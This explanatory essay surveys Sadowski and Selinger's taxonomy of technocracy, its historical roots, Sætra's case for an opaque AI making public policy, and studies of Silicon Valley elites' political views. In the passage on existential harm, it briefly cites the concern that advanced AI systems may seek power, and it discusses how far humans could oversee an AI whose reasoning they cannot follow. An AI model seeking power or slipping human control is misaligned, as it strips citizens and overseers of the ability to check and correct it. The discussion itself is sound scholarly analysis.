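# Sadowski and Selinger's taxonomy of technocracy and its application to Silicon Valley

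## What is technocracy, and why did it need a taxonomy?

Technocracy is rule by people with technical expertise, or the belief that technical methods can find the best answers to social problems. The word combines the Greek words for skill and power. Its first users meant it as praise, but critics now use it as a complaint against targets as different as central bankers, city planners and the founders of software companies. In *Creating a taxonomic tool for technocracy and applying it to Silicon Valley*, Sadowski and Selinger (2014) proposed a scheme for sorting such complaints and tried it out on the Californian technology industry.

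Technocracy needed a taxonomy partly because people use the word for three different things. It can mean that experts hold office. In *Elite Transformation in Advanced Industrial Societies*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1977) began from the dictionary definition of this sense, "government by technicians." It can also mean a method of deciding, in which measurement, forecasts and cost-benefit analysis replace bargaining and votes. A central bank that sets interest rates from economic indicators works this way, and so does an agency that approves a chemical by calculating risks, regardless of who is minister. Finally, it can mean a settled conviction that politics gets in the way of good answers.

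These need not occur together. A physicist can become a minister and govern like any other politician, and someone who has never held office or run a cost-benefit analysis can still think the country would do better without political argument.

### From philosopher-kings to Technocracy Inc.

The idea of technocracy is much older than the word. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, follows Sadowski and Selinger in tracing it to Plato's *Republic*, where philosophers rule because they have knowledge others lack, and to Francis Bacon's scientific utopia, *New Atlantis*. Putnam considers Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century Frenchman, the first theorist of technocracy. Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine that France had lost its nobles, ministers, clergy and rich landlords overnight, and then that it had lost its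 leading scientists, engineers and managers instead. He thought an industrial society would survive the first loss but hardly the second, and concluded that the future belonged to the experts.

William Henry Smyth, a consulting engineer in California, is usually credited with the word "technocracy" in its modern sense. In a January 1919 essay for the magazine *Industrial Management*, reprinted in *Technocracy* (Smyth, 1921), he said he had coined it. He used it to describe what the United States had become during the First World War, when the government pooled the country's scientific knowledge, technical talent and labour and directed them toward one goal. Smyth hoped to keep this arrangement in peacetime, under a National Council of Scientists "supreme over all other National Institutions."

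He did not think of this as rule over anyone. He argued that every earlier ruling class had acted on an instinct to master other people or take what they made, whereas scientists act on an impersonal desire to understand nature and so could lead without wanting to dominate. He called the result industrial democracy. The argument depends entirely on the motives of the council's members, but a body that stands above every other institution controls people whatever its members want. Still, his approving tone was normal at the time. A contributor to the magazine The New Atlantis searched for early uses of "technocracy" and found another that was just as celebratory.

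Thorstein Veblen, an economist and severe critic of business, described a more detailed structure. The last chapter of his book *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) describes a "soviet of technicians," a small executive council that would take over industry if its absentee owners ever gave up control. Engineers who understood resources would sit on the council with spokesmen for transport and the distribution of goods, and economists would advise it. The council would allocate materials and labour, cut out duplicated work and keep consumers supplied.

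Veblen wanted to bar anyone with business training or experience running large concerns from every responsible post. He argued that such people could think only in prices and profits, and would misjudge production even with the best intentions. Taken literally, this rule excludes the founder of a large company, however good an engineer he is. Veblen did not expect any of this to happen soon, because Americans trusted businessmen and, he wrote, regarded technicians as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks."

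Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, tried to turn technocracy into a movement. Around 1919 he started a group called the Technical Alliance, which broke up in 1921. He returned to public notice in 1932, during the Depression, with backing from engineers at Columbia University. That group split too, and in 1933 Scott's part of it became Technocracy Inc. In an essay for The New York Times (2025), the historian Jill Lepore writes that leading technocrats wanted scientists and engineers to replace all of government, including elected officials and civil servants, under a system they called a technate. One branch had more than a quarter of a million members at the movement's height. Elon Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, was among its leaders.

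The technocrats planned to abolish prices. Engineers would first survey how much energy it took to make everything in the country. The state would then give each citizen an equal share of the year's energy in certificates, and shops would charge for goods according to the energy used to make them. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, unused certificates would expire at the end of the year so that nobody could accumulate capital. The technocrats also promised short working hours, by one of their calculations four days of four hours each, followed by three days off. They planned to keep a running record of what each person consumed.

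It did not last, and Jańczuk blames the movement's salute, insignia and military manner, which looked too much like fascism. That may explain why it stayed on the fringe, but the press had already turned on Scott after a rambling national radio address in January 1933, and a leading council of American engineers had disowned him. The historian William Akin argues instead that the movement failed because the technocrats never worked out a political theory of how the change they wanted would come about. They held politics in contempt, which may be why they left this out.

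### Putnam's technocratic mentality

After the war few people called themselves technocrats, though governments employed more and more of the sort of person Scott had wanted in charge. This made the outlook harder to spot. Putnam collected what earlier theorists had written about it and reduced it to six traits:

1. The technocrat thinks that technique should replace politics, and regards his own role as apolitical.
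2. He distrusts politicians and political institutions, which in his view serve sectional interests.
3. He has little sympathy for the openness and equality of democracy, since votes do not carry more weight when the voter knows more.
4. He takes social conflict to be a mistake or a contrivance. People of good will who had the facts would agree.
5. He judges a policy by whether it will work, and has no patience with ideological or moral tests.
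6. He cares about technological progress and output more than about who gets what.

None of the six refers to a degree or a post. They apply to people on the left and the right, and a reader can use them to assess a speech or a business plan as easily as a civil servant.

Putnam then asked whether people with technical training think like this, as most writers had assumed. In 1970 and 1971 he interviewed about a hundred senior civil servants in each of Britain, Germany and Italy. Those with degrees in natural science or engineering fitted the portrait fairly well. In Britain, 46% of the natural scientists agreed that technical considerations should weigh more than political factors in social and economic affairs, a statement close to the first trait on the list, compared with 22% of the officials with humanities degrees. German civil servants may join political parties, and a third of his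 German respondents had done so, compared with one in eleven of the natural scientists among them. A physician in one ministry told him that social conflict was "pathological."

The social scientists did not fit the theory. In Britain and Germany, they liked politics more than the natural scientists did, believed that conflict was real, and talked about social justice. Only 18% of the British social scientists agreed that technical considerations should come first. Putnam concluded that any link between technicians and technocrats has to be shown with evidence, since it does not follow from the definition of either word.

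Conversely, his interviews showed that an official could have the technocratic outlook without any scientific training. One of the officials who most disliked the political side of the job was a lawyer, who compared drafting laws to "watch-repair work" and wished for a minister who was an independent expert and stayed in the post.

Putnam's samples were small. The British one had 24 natural scientists and 11 social scientists, so a single social scientist shifts that group's percentage by nine points. The Italian social scientists, most of whom had actually studied commerce, did not follow the pattern, and many of the German ones were young Social Democrats whom a reforming government had brought in. Putnam could not tell whether a science degree teaches the outlook or attracts people who already have it. Everyone he interviewed also worked for a state, which matters when applying the list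 to private companies because F. F. Ridley, one of the theorists he drew on, thought that technocrats see the state as the only body above particular interests. The six traits can easily be used to describe people outside government, but Putnam's findings about who holds them cover only state officials.

Putnam also observed that technocrats agree that rationality should replace politics, but may rarely agree on which policy is rational when they face a practical question. If so, the conflict they hoped to abolish would continue among the experts themselves.

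### The problem Sadowski and Selinger set out to solve

By the time Sadowski and Selinger wrote, "technocracy" had referred to a wartime economy, a council of engineers, a uniformed movement with its own currency and a state of mind among officials. Sadowski works on the political economy of "smart" technologies and later wrote *Too Smart* (2020), about how digital companies extract data and use it to control people. The Tow Center's *Contributors to the Critical Discourse*, a guide to people who write about technology, lists Selinger among the "cross-over academics," separately from critics who make their living from books. Their eight-page article appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Technology in Society* in August 2014.

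Sadowski and Selinger complain in their paper's abstract that critics had attacked technocracy in "piecemeal fashion," one aspect at a time, and that nobody had classified the problem as a whole. As a result, they argue, it is hard to determine when an allegation of technocracy is true and how far a new case continues old problems.

The word "technocrat" creates two difficulties. The first is that it can describe either an outlook or an office. If a critic calls the head of a software company a technocrat because of his outlook, the executive can correctly reply that he holds no public office and coerces no one, which doesn't address the criticism. The second is that comparisons with earlier technocrats are hard to assess. The executive may sound like Howard Scott, but Scott wanted to abolish prices, while Veblen wanted to remove businessmen from control of industry. Without an agreed list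 of features, we can't tell whether the resemblance goes deeper than a liking for engineers.

Sadowski, citing his 2014 article with Selinger, later summarised technocracy as an ideology that gives technical and scientific expertise authority over other ways of knowing and doing, treats optimisation and objectivity as the primary values, and holds that every problem has an engineering solution. Technocracy Inc. used to illustrate that last belief with a streetcar. If passengers insist on riding on the dangerous outer platform, laws and fines will not stop them, so the solution is to build streetcars without platforms. This is a good solution for streetcars, but it is ideological to assume that an economic depression is the same sort of problem.

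This puts their conception nearest to the third sense of the word, the outlook, so it can apply to people who have never held office. Jańczuk reports that they treat technocracy as a subset of paternalism, because technocrats try to control society by offering optimisation and objectivity as practical alternatives to inefficient politics. Paternalism means restricting or steering people's choices for their own good, whether or not they agree to it. A standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. On this view, technocrats think they know what is best for people, as other paternalists do, but justify this by their technical knowledge. It also follows that someone who uses technical power only to get rich is not a technocrat, since he doesn't claim to be acting for anyone's good. In a company, the desire to help people and the desire for profit may be hard to separate.

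The claim that technocracy is a subset of paternalism may be too strong. Defenders of expert government often have in mind a division of labour in which voters and their representatives choose the goals and experts find the most efficient way to reach them. An expert who keeps to that arrangement doesn't override anyone's judgement of their own good, so he is hardly a paternalist, though many people would still call him a technocrat. CSPO, a research centre for science policy, announced the article with the line "Technocrats tend to ask questions of 'how,' not 'why.'" Under this division of labour, experts ought to ask "how" because voters and their representatives have already settled the "why".

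The criticism applies when nobody has chosen the goal, or when a choice of method settles it without anyone noticing. Scott's energy survey is an example of the second problem. Once it was complete, his engineers were to eliminate the energy that businessmen put into luxury goods and profits. The survey measured energy use, but counting luxuries as waste required a judgment about what people ought to want.

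Sadowski and Selinger's taxonomy covers the domains in which technocracy emerges, the means by which technocrats exercise power and the harms that follow. One has to know all three, including who is harmed, to tell whether the experts in a particular case are advising or ruling.

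## How does the taxonomy classify technocratic power?

The taxonomy classifies technocratic power by where the experts' power arises, how it reaches people and what it does to them. The descriptions of the categories below are based on the abstract of Sadowski and Selinger's article and on scholars who have used the taxonomy, chiefly Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*.

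### Domains, means and harms

A domain is the part of society in which technocratic power arises. Sætra names government as one of the several "central domains" that Sadowski and Selinger write about. They also applied the taxonomy to an industry, so it presumably covers power outside the state. The domain affects what people can do about a decision they dislike. Residents can vote out a city council or take it to court, while users of a software product can usually only complain or leave, and leaving is hard when everyone they know uses it.

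The means are the ways technocrats exercise power. A mandate is a binding rule or decision, such as a tax or a building code. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice looks, without forbidding any option. For example, a canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf. Technological mediation steers people through the design of the devices and systems they use, as Technocracy Inc.'s streetcar without platforms would have done.

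Sætra treats mandates as the most direct of these means and technological mediation as the least direct. But technological mediation can constrain people more forcefully than a mandate. A passenger can ignore a rule against riding on the platform, or a poster advising against it, but cannot ride there if the builders left the platform off.

The taxonomy also has three categories of harm. People suffer political harm when they lose power and influence over decisions that affect them. Existential harm is the reduction of people to data and controllable behaviour. Discursive harm occurs when technocratic ideas dominate public debate and narrow what people can usefully say in it.

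"Existential harm" is an unfortunate name because writers on AI use "existential risk" for threats such as human extinction. Sadowski and Selinger's category includes harm to one person on an ordinary working day, such as a warehouse worker whose manager knows only how many items she handles per hour. In her article, Jańczuk borrows from existential-risk analysis the danger that advanced AI systems, or the people who own them, will seek power. She also describes a "self-reification" in which people come to see themselves as machines, the product of data and algorithms, which is close to existential harm except that people do it to themselves.

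### An invented case: slowing the traffic

Suppose a city wants cars to slow down on the road past a school. A speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour, enforced with fines, is a mandate. A sign that shows drivers their speed is a nudge. A governor, a device that prevents a car from exceeding the limit, is technological mediation. The city would probably need a law, which is itself a mandate, to get governors into private cars.

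Whether the speed limit does political harm depends on how the city set it. Residents keep their say if the elected council voted for it after a public meeting, but they lose some of that say if the traffic department took the figure from a model and nobody could challenge it. In both cases, a driver can still break the limit in an emergency and explain himself to a magistrate afterwards.

The sign is probably harmless if it keeps no records. But the city could have it read number plates, store each driver's history and display whichever message has worked best on similar drivers. The city would then be treating the driver as a pattern of behaviour to adjust, which is existential harm, even though he can still choose to speed.

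The governor takes away the freedom that the speed limit left drivers to go faster and argue about it later, even when a parent is driving an injured child to hospital. But it can work without recording anything about anyone, so it does less to turn drivers into data than the sign with the camera. One could still object that it treats them as behaviour to control.

Discursive harm could accompany any of these measures. It would occur if the city discussed only which speed gives the fewest injuries for a given delay, and nobody took seriously residents' proposals to close the road to cars. A critic therefore cannot infer the harm from the means, because much depends on who chose the speed, what the city records and which proposals were considered.

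### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra also uses traffic as an example. He suggests that AI could improve on fixed speed limits and traffic lights if the goal is to keep cars moving while minimising casualties. Drivers could go faster when there is little danger and would not wait needlessly at red lights. He then considers what would follow if governments extended this approach to taxes, pandemics and other policy areas.

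He uses the taxonomy's categories to limit his subject. The domain is government, the means are mainly mandates, and the harms are political. He largely sets aside surveillance, bias and loss of freedom, and assumes the AI works without detailed profiles of individuals. He chooses an extreme case, in which policy comes from a highly automated system that people cannot easily understand. He admits the case is "rigged to trigger the alarms" of anyone concerned about democracy.

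The technocrats Sætra has in mind are experts in science and technology, not in politics. Politicians or the people, not these experts, choose society's goals. He considers this consistent with Sadowski and Selinger's picture of technocrats as influential but still largely under the control of elected politicians. In an AI technocracy, computers take over the experts' role.

To avoid getting lost in technical details, he asks readers to imagine that a society has found a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals, constraints and information, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that it makes much better policies than human experts, and nobody has found a major error so far. But nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even after the fact. He asks whether the society should use it.

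Sætra's argument that it should has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should carry out the policies that do best by this standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

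Sætra provisionally concluded that AI should have the power to find and enact policies. Strictly, his third premise supports this only in the areas it mentions, and the premise is a stipulation. He did not think that the AI of 2020 could govern, and wrote that until some AI can, readers may consider his paper "null and void." Two experiments encouraged him. In one, a system called the AI Economist designed tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. In the other, WeBuildAI, people helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought the outcome was fairer.

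### Participation, legitimacy and morality

Sætra calls his defence shallow partly because it is incomplete until he answers five objections. One comes from Aristotle, who called humans political animals, and holds that people need full political participation to be satisfied. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, that a hedonist might prefer wealth and leisure, and that few people are politically active anyway. If the objection worked, it would also count against representative democracy. This fairly answers the demand for *full* participation, but someone who never attends a council meeting may still value being able to, just as people who never sue anyone value the courts.

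Another objection is that people will not accept a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that everyone in an AI technocracy would be equally free to debate society's values and equally excluded from making policy, which is more equality than any democracy offers. He also cites Hobbes, who held that a government's legitimacy comes from a social contract that provides security. Neither answer should persuade someone who thinks legitimacy requires a share in decisions, because equal exclusion still gives nobody a share and Hobbes starts from a different view of legitimacy.

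His better answer is that citizens could help design the algorithms, as they did in WeBuildAI. He later became warier of such claims. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022), which he co-wrote, criticizes AI researchers for calling work on voting and social choice "democratic" when it is only loosely connected to democracy's political and historical meaning. WeBuildAI relies partly on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Helping to set the preferences of a food-delivery algorithm is a form of participation, but a far more limited one than governing.

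Another objection is that computers cannot be moral and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out self-driving cars, fraud detection and even brake assist. He adds that a machine with no morals has none to corrupt, which may be an advantage over politicians. His examples defeat the objection as he words it, but a critic could narrow it, since brake assist helps drivers do what they are already trying to do, whereas a tax policy takes from some people to give to others. People can also misuse a machine that cannot itself be corrupted. Sætra seems to see this, because he ends up treating the objection as a question about who is accountable.

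### Transparency and accountability

The AI's reasoning may be beyond human understanding, which would make the AI hard to control. Sætra replies that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that citizens could judge the AI by its results, as they would an economist's tax reform. He even argues that AI *is* transparent, because "if nothing is hidden or secret, a decision is by definition transparent."

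This last reply is mistaken because having access to a system is not the same as understanding it. If a government used a neural network to stop a woman's benefits, it could publish every number inside the network and she would still not know why she lost them. She needs a reason she can dispute, and good average results do not give her one. The condition that nothing is secret may also not be met, since a company that sells such a system has commercial reasons to keep it private.

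The comparison with human experts is more persuasive, but a minister who doubts one economist can ask another to check the work. Nobody can check the magical decision box this way, because by stipulation nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. Judging by results works well for traffic lights, where a bad setting shows up within days, but poorly for pensions or climate policy, where the results arrive decades later and have many other causes.

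The philosopher John Danaher had already argued that opacity in existing government does not excuse more serious opacity in algorithms. Sætra responds that his argument only requires AI technocracy to be better than what we have. He would welcome a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse, in which government became more efficient and the rest of political life stayed the same. He and Danaher disagree about whether the rest would stay the same.

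Discussing the transparency of "AI" in general may also be a mistake. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) criticise research on the public sector for treating AI as a single category. A program that calculates benefits from written rules can be open to line-by-line inspection, unlike a large neural network. Sætra's box represents the hardest case, so his argument has little bearing on the easier ones.

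Accountability is the last of his five objections. Politicians answer for their officials because they control them, and they would not control an AI technocrat in the same way. Sætra proposes to hold the producers legally responsible, or to set up a human council to supervise the machines. The council would also face the transparency problem, since members who can't follow the AI's reasoning can check only its results. Sætra acknowledges that few people can exercise this kind of control, and wants to educate the public so that more can. Until then, most of the qualified candidates would be technical experts, which would put AI under the control of human technocrats, whose biases he had hoped it would avoid.

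### Who controls the makers?

Sætra concludes that the objections do not defeat AI technocracy if it meets certain conditions. It needs backups and a way for humans to intervene, because AI systems can fail when circumstances change. For example, many models trained on normal behaviour had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic. People must also keep democratic control of society's values and direction, through either a reduced form of representative government or new forms of participation. Finally, someone must supervise the AI for bias, unintended effects and the influence of its makers.

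He sees the makers as a greater problem than the opacity. He agrees with Danaher that putting AI in power in a sense puts the companies and individuals who create it in power, and notes that most of them aim to maximise profit. If the box were a mystical object, he argues, no particular group would have a reason to object to its rule. But political harm usually involves one group losing power to another, and by imagining a box with no maker, he removes the group that would gain power. The thought experiment can therefore show that people might accept decisions they don't understand, but not that they should accept them from a company.

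Sætra relies on public debate about values to keep the system democratic, but he left discursive harm out of his analysis. If technocratic ideas dominate that debate, citizens may favour the goals that are easiest to measure, which the machine will then pursue very efficiently.

The first premise also assumes that a society can settle its values before anyone makes policy. In the traffic example, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth preventing one injury. Few people could answer before seeing how different speeds would affect them, and many would change their answer after living with the result. Sætra made a similar point in a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He argued that a society's goals are not a "predetermined output" for a system to aim at, because people keep re-establishing them through the democratic process.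 He also warned that the builders of such systems would have many opportunities to shape politics, and advised against going "all out" on technocracy. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his 2020 argument.

### Harms without benefits

Sætra borrowed the taxonomy's categories but rejected what he called Sadowski and Selinger's "implicit position that technocracy is by definition a bad thing." The taxonomy covers harms but not benefits, so a governor that saved several children's lives a year would be classified only as a loss of freedom or influence.

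The best reply is that a tool for diagnosing harm doesn't have to weigh benefits as well. A leaflet that lists a drug's side effects does not imply that nobody should take the drug. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) classifies only the harms of algorithmic systems, to help the people who build them anticipate the consequences. A city that used Sadowski and Selinger's list in this way would know what to guard against when it fitted the governors, but it would need other information to decide whether to fit them. However, according to Sætra, Sadowski and Selinger want to equip people to "combat technocracy," and a list of harms can't establish that people should combat it.

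Sætra also thinks that anyone who assumes democracy is valuable will find fault with whatever challenges it. He recommends an agnostic attitude, partly because it would make democrats explain why democracy is good. At a later seminar, according to the University of Oslo, he concluded that people who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it. His criticism of assuming democracy's value applies mainly to political harm, since someone who doesn't much value elections can still dislike being reduced to data or having only engineers listened to. Sætra's own starting point is not quite agnostic either, because his premises treat politics as a way of finding and enacting the best policies, which favours judging democracy by its results.

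His remaining complaint is that Sadowski and Selinger called technocracy ill-defined when political science had plenty of definitions. He cites Jean Meynaud, who defined it as a system in which technically trained experts rule because of their specialist knowledge and their position in dominant institutions. The field does have many definitions, but they conflict. Alfred Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, calls the term "pretty nebulous" and finds that scholars use it to mean rule by experts, bureaucrats or elites in general, and even the belief that policy needs to be based on evidence.

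Still, at least one distinction in the literature would have helped. Jańczuk reports that the political theorist Stefan Rummens separates technocracy, in which expertise is itself the source of legitimate power, from a "technocratic style" in which elected politicians give experts a democratic mandate. Two agencies could work in the same domain by the same means but differ in whether they have such a mandate, which bears directly on whether anyone suffers political harm.

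### Moore's architects and van Bentum's institutions

Moore classifies technocrats by the level at which they work. "Engineering" technocrats treat politics as a set of problems and keep intervening to solve them, which requires them to predict how people will behave. "Architectural" technocrats doubt that anyone can predict this, so they design laws and institutions within which individuals and competing firms can find their own solutions, and then try to leave the system alone. In the invented city, an engineer would adjust the speed limit every hour, while an architect might make insurers pay the full cost of accidents and let them compete to find ways of slowing their customers down.

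Architects sound more modest, but Moore argues that they can be just as arrogant, because they may think that only they understand how little anyone knows. That gives them a motive to protect their design from voters. He mentions the Western economists who helped to restructure institutions in post-Soviet Eastern Europe. Someone must also decide which problems to leave to individuals. In Miami, some buildings have private sea walls, which can divert floodwater onto the neighbours' land. Whether flooding is a private or a collective problem is therefore a political question, and an architectural technocrat may answer it before anyone else can discuss it.

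The taxonomy could classify the insurance law as a mandate, but that would leave out much of this. Its means describe how power reaches the person it finally affects. In the architect's city, that person deals with an insurer and doesn't see the expert who designed the market. The insurer may offer a discount for driving slowly, which looks like a private nudge.

Hanna van Bentum's *Ontologies of technocracy* reviews the literature and sorts it by what scholars think technocracy is. Some identify it with people of a particular education and mentality who serve in cabinets and ministries. Others study a shift of power to institutions outside electoral politics, such as central banks and international organisations. A third group sees it as a way of reasoning about government, which she calls governmentality, and looks for it in public discourse and everyday practice. A critic who uses Sadowski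 and Selinger's taxonomy can describe the harm a central bank does without knowing whether the remedy is to replace its governor, change its legal powers or question the economics that everyone there takes for granted.

Van Bentum also records what scholars think causes technocracy. They link the first kind to crises and low trust in politics, the second to globalisation, economic crises and centralisation, and the third to long developments such as industrialisation. According to Sætra, Sadowski and Selinger noticed the connection with crises, but none of the taxonomy's three parts covers causes. Two cities might fit the same speed governors to the same cars, but a city that hands its roads to engineers because residents have stopped trusting the council has a different problem from one that does so on the orders of a national agency.

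## Does Silicon Valley fit the description?

Silicon Valley fits the taxonomy awkwardly because most of its leaders hold no public office. Many also want less government, whereas Howard Scott's engineers wanted to replace it. Sadowski and Selinger still applied the taxonomy to the industry. The parts of their argument that other writers quote describe how a political question can come to look technical.

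*Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) quotes Sadowski and Selinger's observation that technocrats who treat technological advance as inevitable can present their own actions as "merely being the outcome of rational, mechanical processes." Suppose a ride-hailing company offers to carry passengers in a city where the buses run late, and tells the council that apps are going to replace buses anyway. If the council accepts that claim, it will discuss how the city should adapt and forget to ask whether the city wants the change. It may also overlook that the company chose to enter the city and chose what to charge.

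Sætra reports another of Sadowski and Selinger's points, that governments increasingly let private companies solve public problems. This need not be technocratic. Cities have long paid contractors to collect rubbish while the council decides how often they come. But if a ride-hailing company provides public transport and also defines the problem to be solved, the question of what the city owes a pensioner on its outskirts becomes one about waiting times and the cost per trip.

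The company's engineers will then ask how to shorten the average wait, which may fall fastest if the cars stay in the crowded centre. By choosing to measure the average wait, the engineers have already decided whom the service is for, though they may think they have only made it efficient. After the line about technocrats asking "how" and not "why", CSPO's notice about the article quotes Sadowski and Selinger as saying that the technocrats' world "may be rife with design problems" but seems to have almost no moral ones.

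### The libertarian reading

Silicon Valley can instead be read as libertarian. Libertarians think the state should protect people from force and fraud and otherwise leave them alone, so they ought to dislike technocrats as much as any other rulers. Dotson argues that the industry's hands-off attitude leads to technocracy anyway, and he examines two beliefs that he thinks have this effect.

One is technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Dotson doubts that many scholars hold this as a theory of history, and is more interested in its effects as a habit of mind. Officials who believe they can't steer a technology don't try to. Its makers and buyers then shape it, which seems to confirm that it couldn't be steered. His example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when talk of "agribusiness" made large industrial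 farms seem like the next stage of progress and helped turn farm policy towards corporate subsidies. The government was very active in this case, so a belief in determinism doesn't always accompany a small state.

The other belief is permissionless innovation. Its supporters think people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that these will do serious harm. Dotson traces the phrase to Vinton Cerf of Google and takes his main statement of the idea from Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. Supporters expect experiments to produce unforeseen benefits and people to adapt to whatever goes wrong, but unlike determinists, they don't claim to know where technology is heading.

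This looks more like the opposite of technocracy. Sadowski and Selinger's technocrat believes that technical methods can find the best answer to a social problem, whereas Thierer's innovator doubts that anyone knows the answer in advance. Dotson can call both beliefs technocratic because he uses the word differently, as he acknowledges in a note. He means a regime in which government sees its job as obeying the supposed logic of technology and adapting citizens to it.

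By that definition, almost any lightly regulated market could count as a technocracy, which seems too broad. If ten firms compete for customers who can easily switch, no expert rules anyone. Dotson is more convincing about people who never chose the product. Renting rooms through Airbnb can undermine the hotel taxes that pay for safety inspections. Uber competes with Alexandria Union Cab, a cooperative of about 225 taxi drivers who own the firm and help run it. These drivers can't escape Uber's effects by declining to install the app. Their main way of influencing those effects is regulation. Permissionless innovation denies them that until they can make a compelling case that the harm is serious, which Dotson calls "innovation without representation."

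It also explains how opposition to government can coexist with rule by private experts. When a city stops setting taxi fares and one app dominates the market, the app's engineers write the formula for the fare and decide which driver gets which passenger. A libertarian who objects only to coercion by the state has no complaint about this, and the engineers can sincerely believe in free markets while they optimise everything inside the company. *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (Nachtwey and Seidl, 2020) quotes a 2013 book in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jared Cohen called the digital world "the world's largest ungoverned space." Even if states governed little of it, Google's engineers decided which pages people found first. Whether such control amounts to ruling depends largely on how easily people can switch to another service.

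### What technology entrepreneurs want from government

Dotson worked mostly from the writings of think tanks, and he admits that only a small but influential group used the phrase "permissionless innovation." A February 2017 survey tests the libertarian reading more directly. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) approached 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies (16%) and excluded the 88 that came from people who were neither American citizens nor residents.

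Only 23.5% of the entrepreneurs said they would like to live in a society where government does nothing except provide defence and police protection. In a parallel survey of the public, 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans agreed with the same statement. Among the entrepreneurs, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% supported higher taxes on people who make more than a million dollars a year.

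They were far less friendly to regulation. Most thought the government should make it easier to fire workers (82%) and wanted labour unions to lose influence (74%). When the researchers offered four combinations of policies, 60.1% chose a government that taxes the wealthy to fund social programmes but does not regulate business tightly. The next highest share was 36.3%, among Democrats in the public. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), written by one of the researchers for Crooked Timber, says the findings made the team rethink "the Silicon Valley ideology," which many pundits equate with libertarianism.

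The survey therefore counts against a purely libertarian reading, but it only partly supports the technocratic one. The entrepreneurs preferred privately run social programmes to government-run ones, and they tended to disagree that the government runs programmes for the poor well. People with these views would probably welcome companies using public money to solve public problems.

On the other hand, they had great faith in prices. The researchers asked some of them whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Almost all said yes, 93% for Uber and 96% for the florists, so they weren't just defending their own industry. People who are happy for prices to determine who gets goods don't need an expert to allocate them, and few of these respondents would have agreed with Scott, who wanted to abolish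 prices. The survey's policy scales covered redistribution, regulation, globalisation and social issues, but not whether technical considerations should outweigh political ones, which Putnam had asked his civil servants.

The survey is also nearly ten years old, and three quarters of the respondents had supported Hillary Clinton. Fortune (2025) reported that chief executives, venture capitalists and founders were increasingly adopting conservative or libertarian ideas, while many of their employees remained liberal. An essay in American Affairs disputes that the industry shifted to the right, arguing that it was always in tension with the Democrats. It also argues that people in technology want "a government that can do things" and object to regulation because it slows progress, not because it limits freedom. If so, some of the industry's apparent libertarianism is closer to the last of Putnam's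 six traits, a concern with technological progress and output.

### The solutionist entrepreneur

Solutionism is the belief that technology, usually in the hands of the people who build it, can solve social problems. Nachtwey and Seidl give the example of Even, a company that offered an algorithm to help people with money troubles manage their budgets. Solutionists prefer such tools to a higher minimum wage or stronger unions because they think the trouble comes from inefficiency rather than from who has money and power.

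To find out how common the belief is, they collected 2,326 paragraphs of speeches, interviews and other public statements by 30 people on the 2015 Forbes list of the richest Americans. All 30, including Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, had played leading roles in technology companies founded after 1996. For comparison, the researchers took about 1.5 million paragraphs from the technology magazine *Wired* and 161,000 from the *Harvard Business Review*. Coders read 1,518 passages and sorted them by the value each appealed to, such as free competition, efficiency or solving social problems. For example, they classed a passage as solutionist because it justified driverless cars by citing the million people who die on the roads each year. An algorithm then used these examples to estimate how common each value was in the rest.

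Solutionism came first among the tech elite, closely followed by faith in markets and in efficiency. Solutionism became more common in *Wired* after the dot-com crash but remained marginal in the *Harvard Business Review*. The University of Basel's *Improving the world a la Silicon Valley* describes the same pattern in the study's 2023 version.

A person who sees poverty as an inefficiency has turned a political problem into a technical one, which is probably the best evidence for the technocracy reading. But the solutionist admires entrepreneurs who get rich by doing good, and they are not exactly technocrats. In Nachtwey and Seidl's scheme, people who value efficiency look up to engineers and professional experts instead. The solutionist has little time for an inventor who can't sell anything. Page once said that "you don't want to be Tesla," meaning the inventor, who could barely fund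 his own research. Veblen would have excluded anyone with this attitude from his council of engineers.

Many of these people aren't technicians either. *A class for itself* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) found that only 46 of the 100 richest people in technology had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Their claim to be heard on social problems seems to rest at least as much on having built a successful company as on expert knowledge.

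### Merit and democracy on Twitter

Brockmann and colleagues wanted to know how this group regards democracy. They approached all 100 people and got one face-to-face interview, so they compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English with the same number of tweets from ordinary American users. The tech elite used words related to merit about twice as often. The researchers also concluded that the elite has a contradictory relationship with democracy. In its tweets, words about power tended to appear with words about money and with words about democracy, but words about money did not tend to appear with words about democracy.

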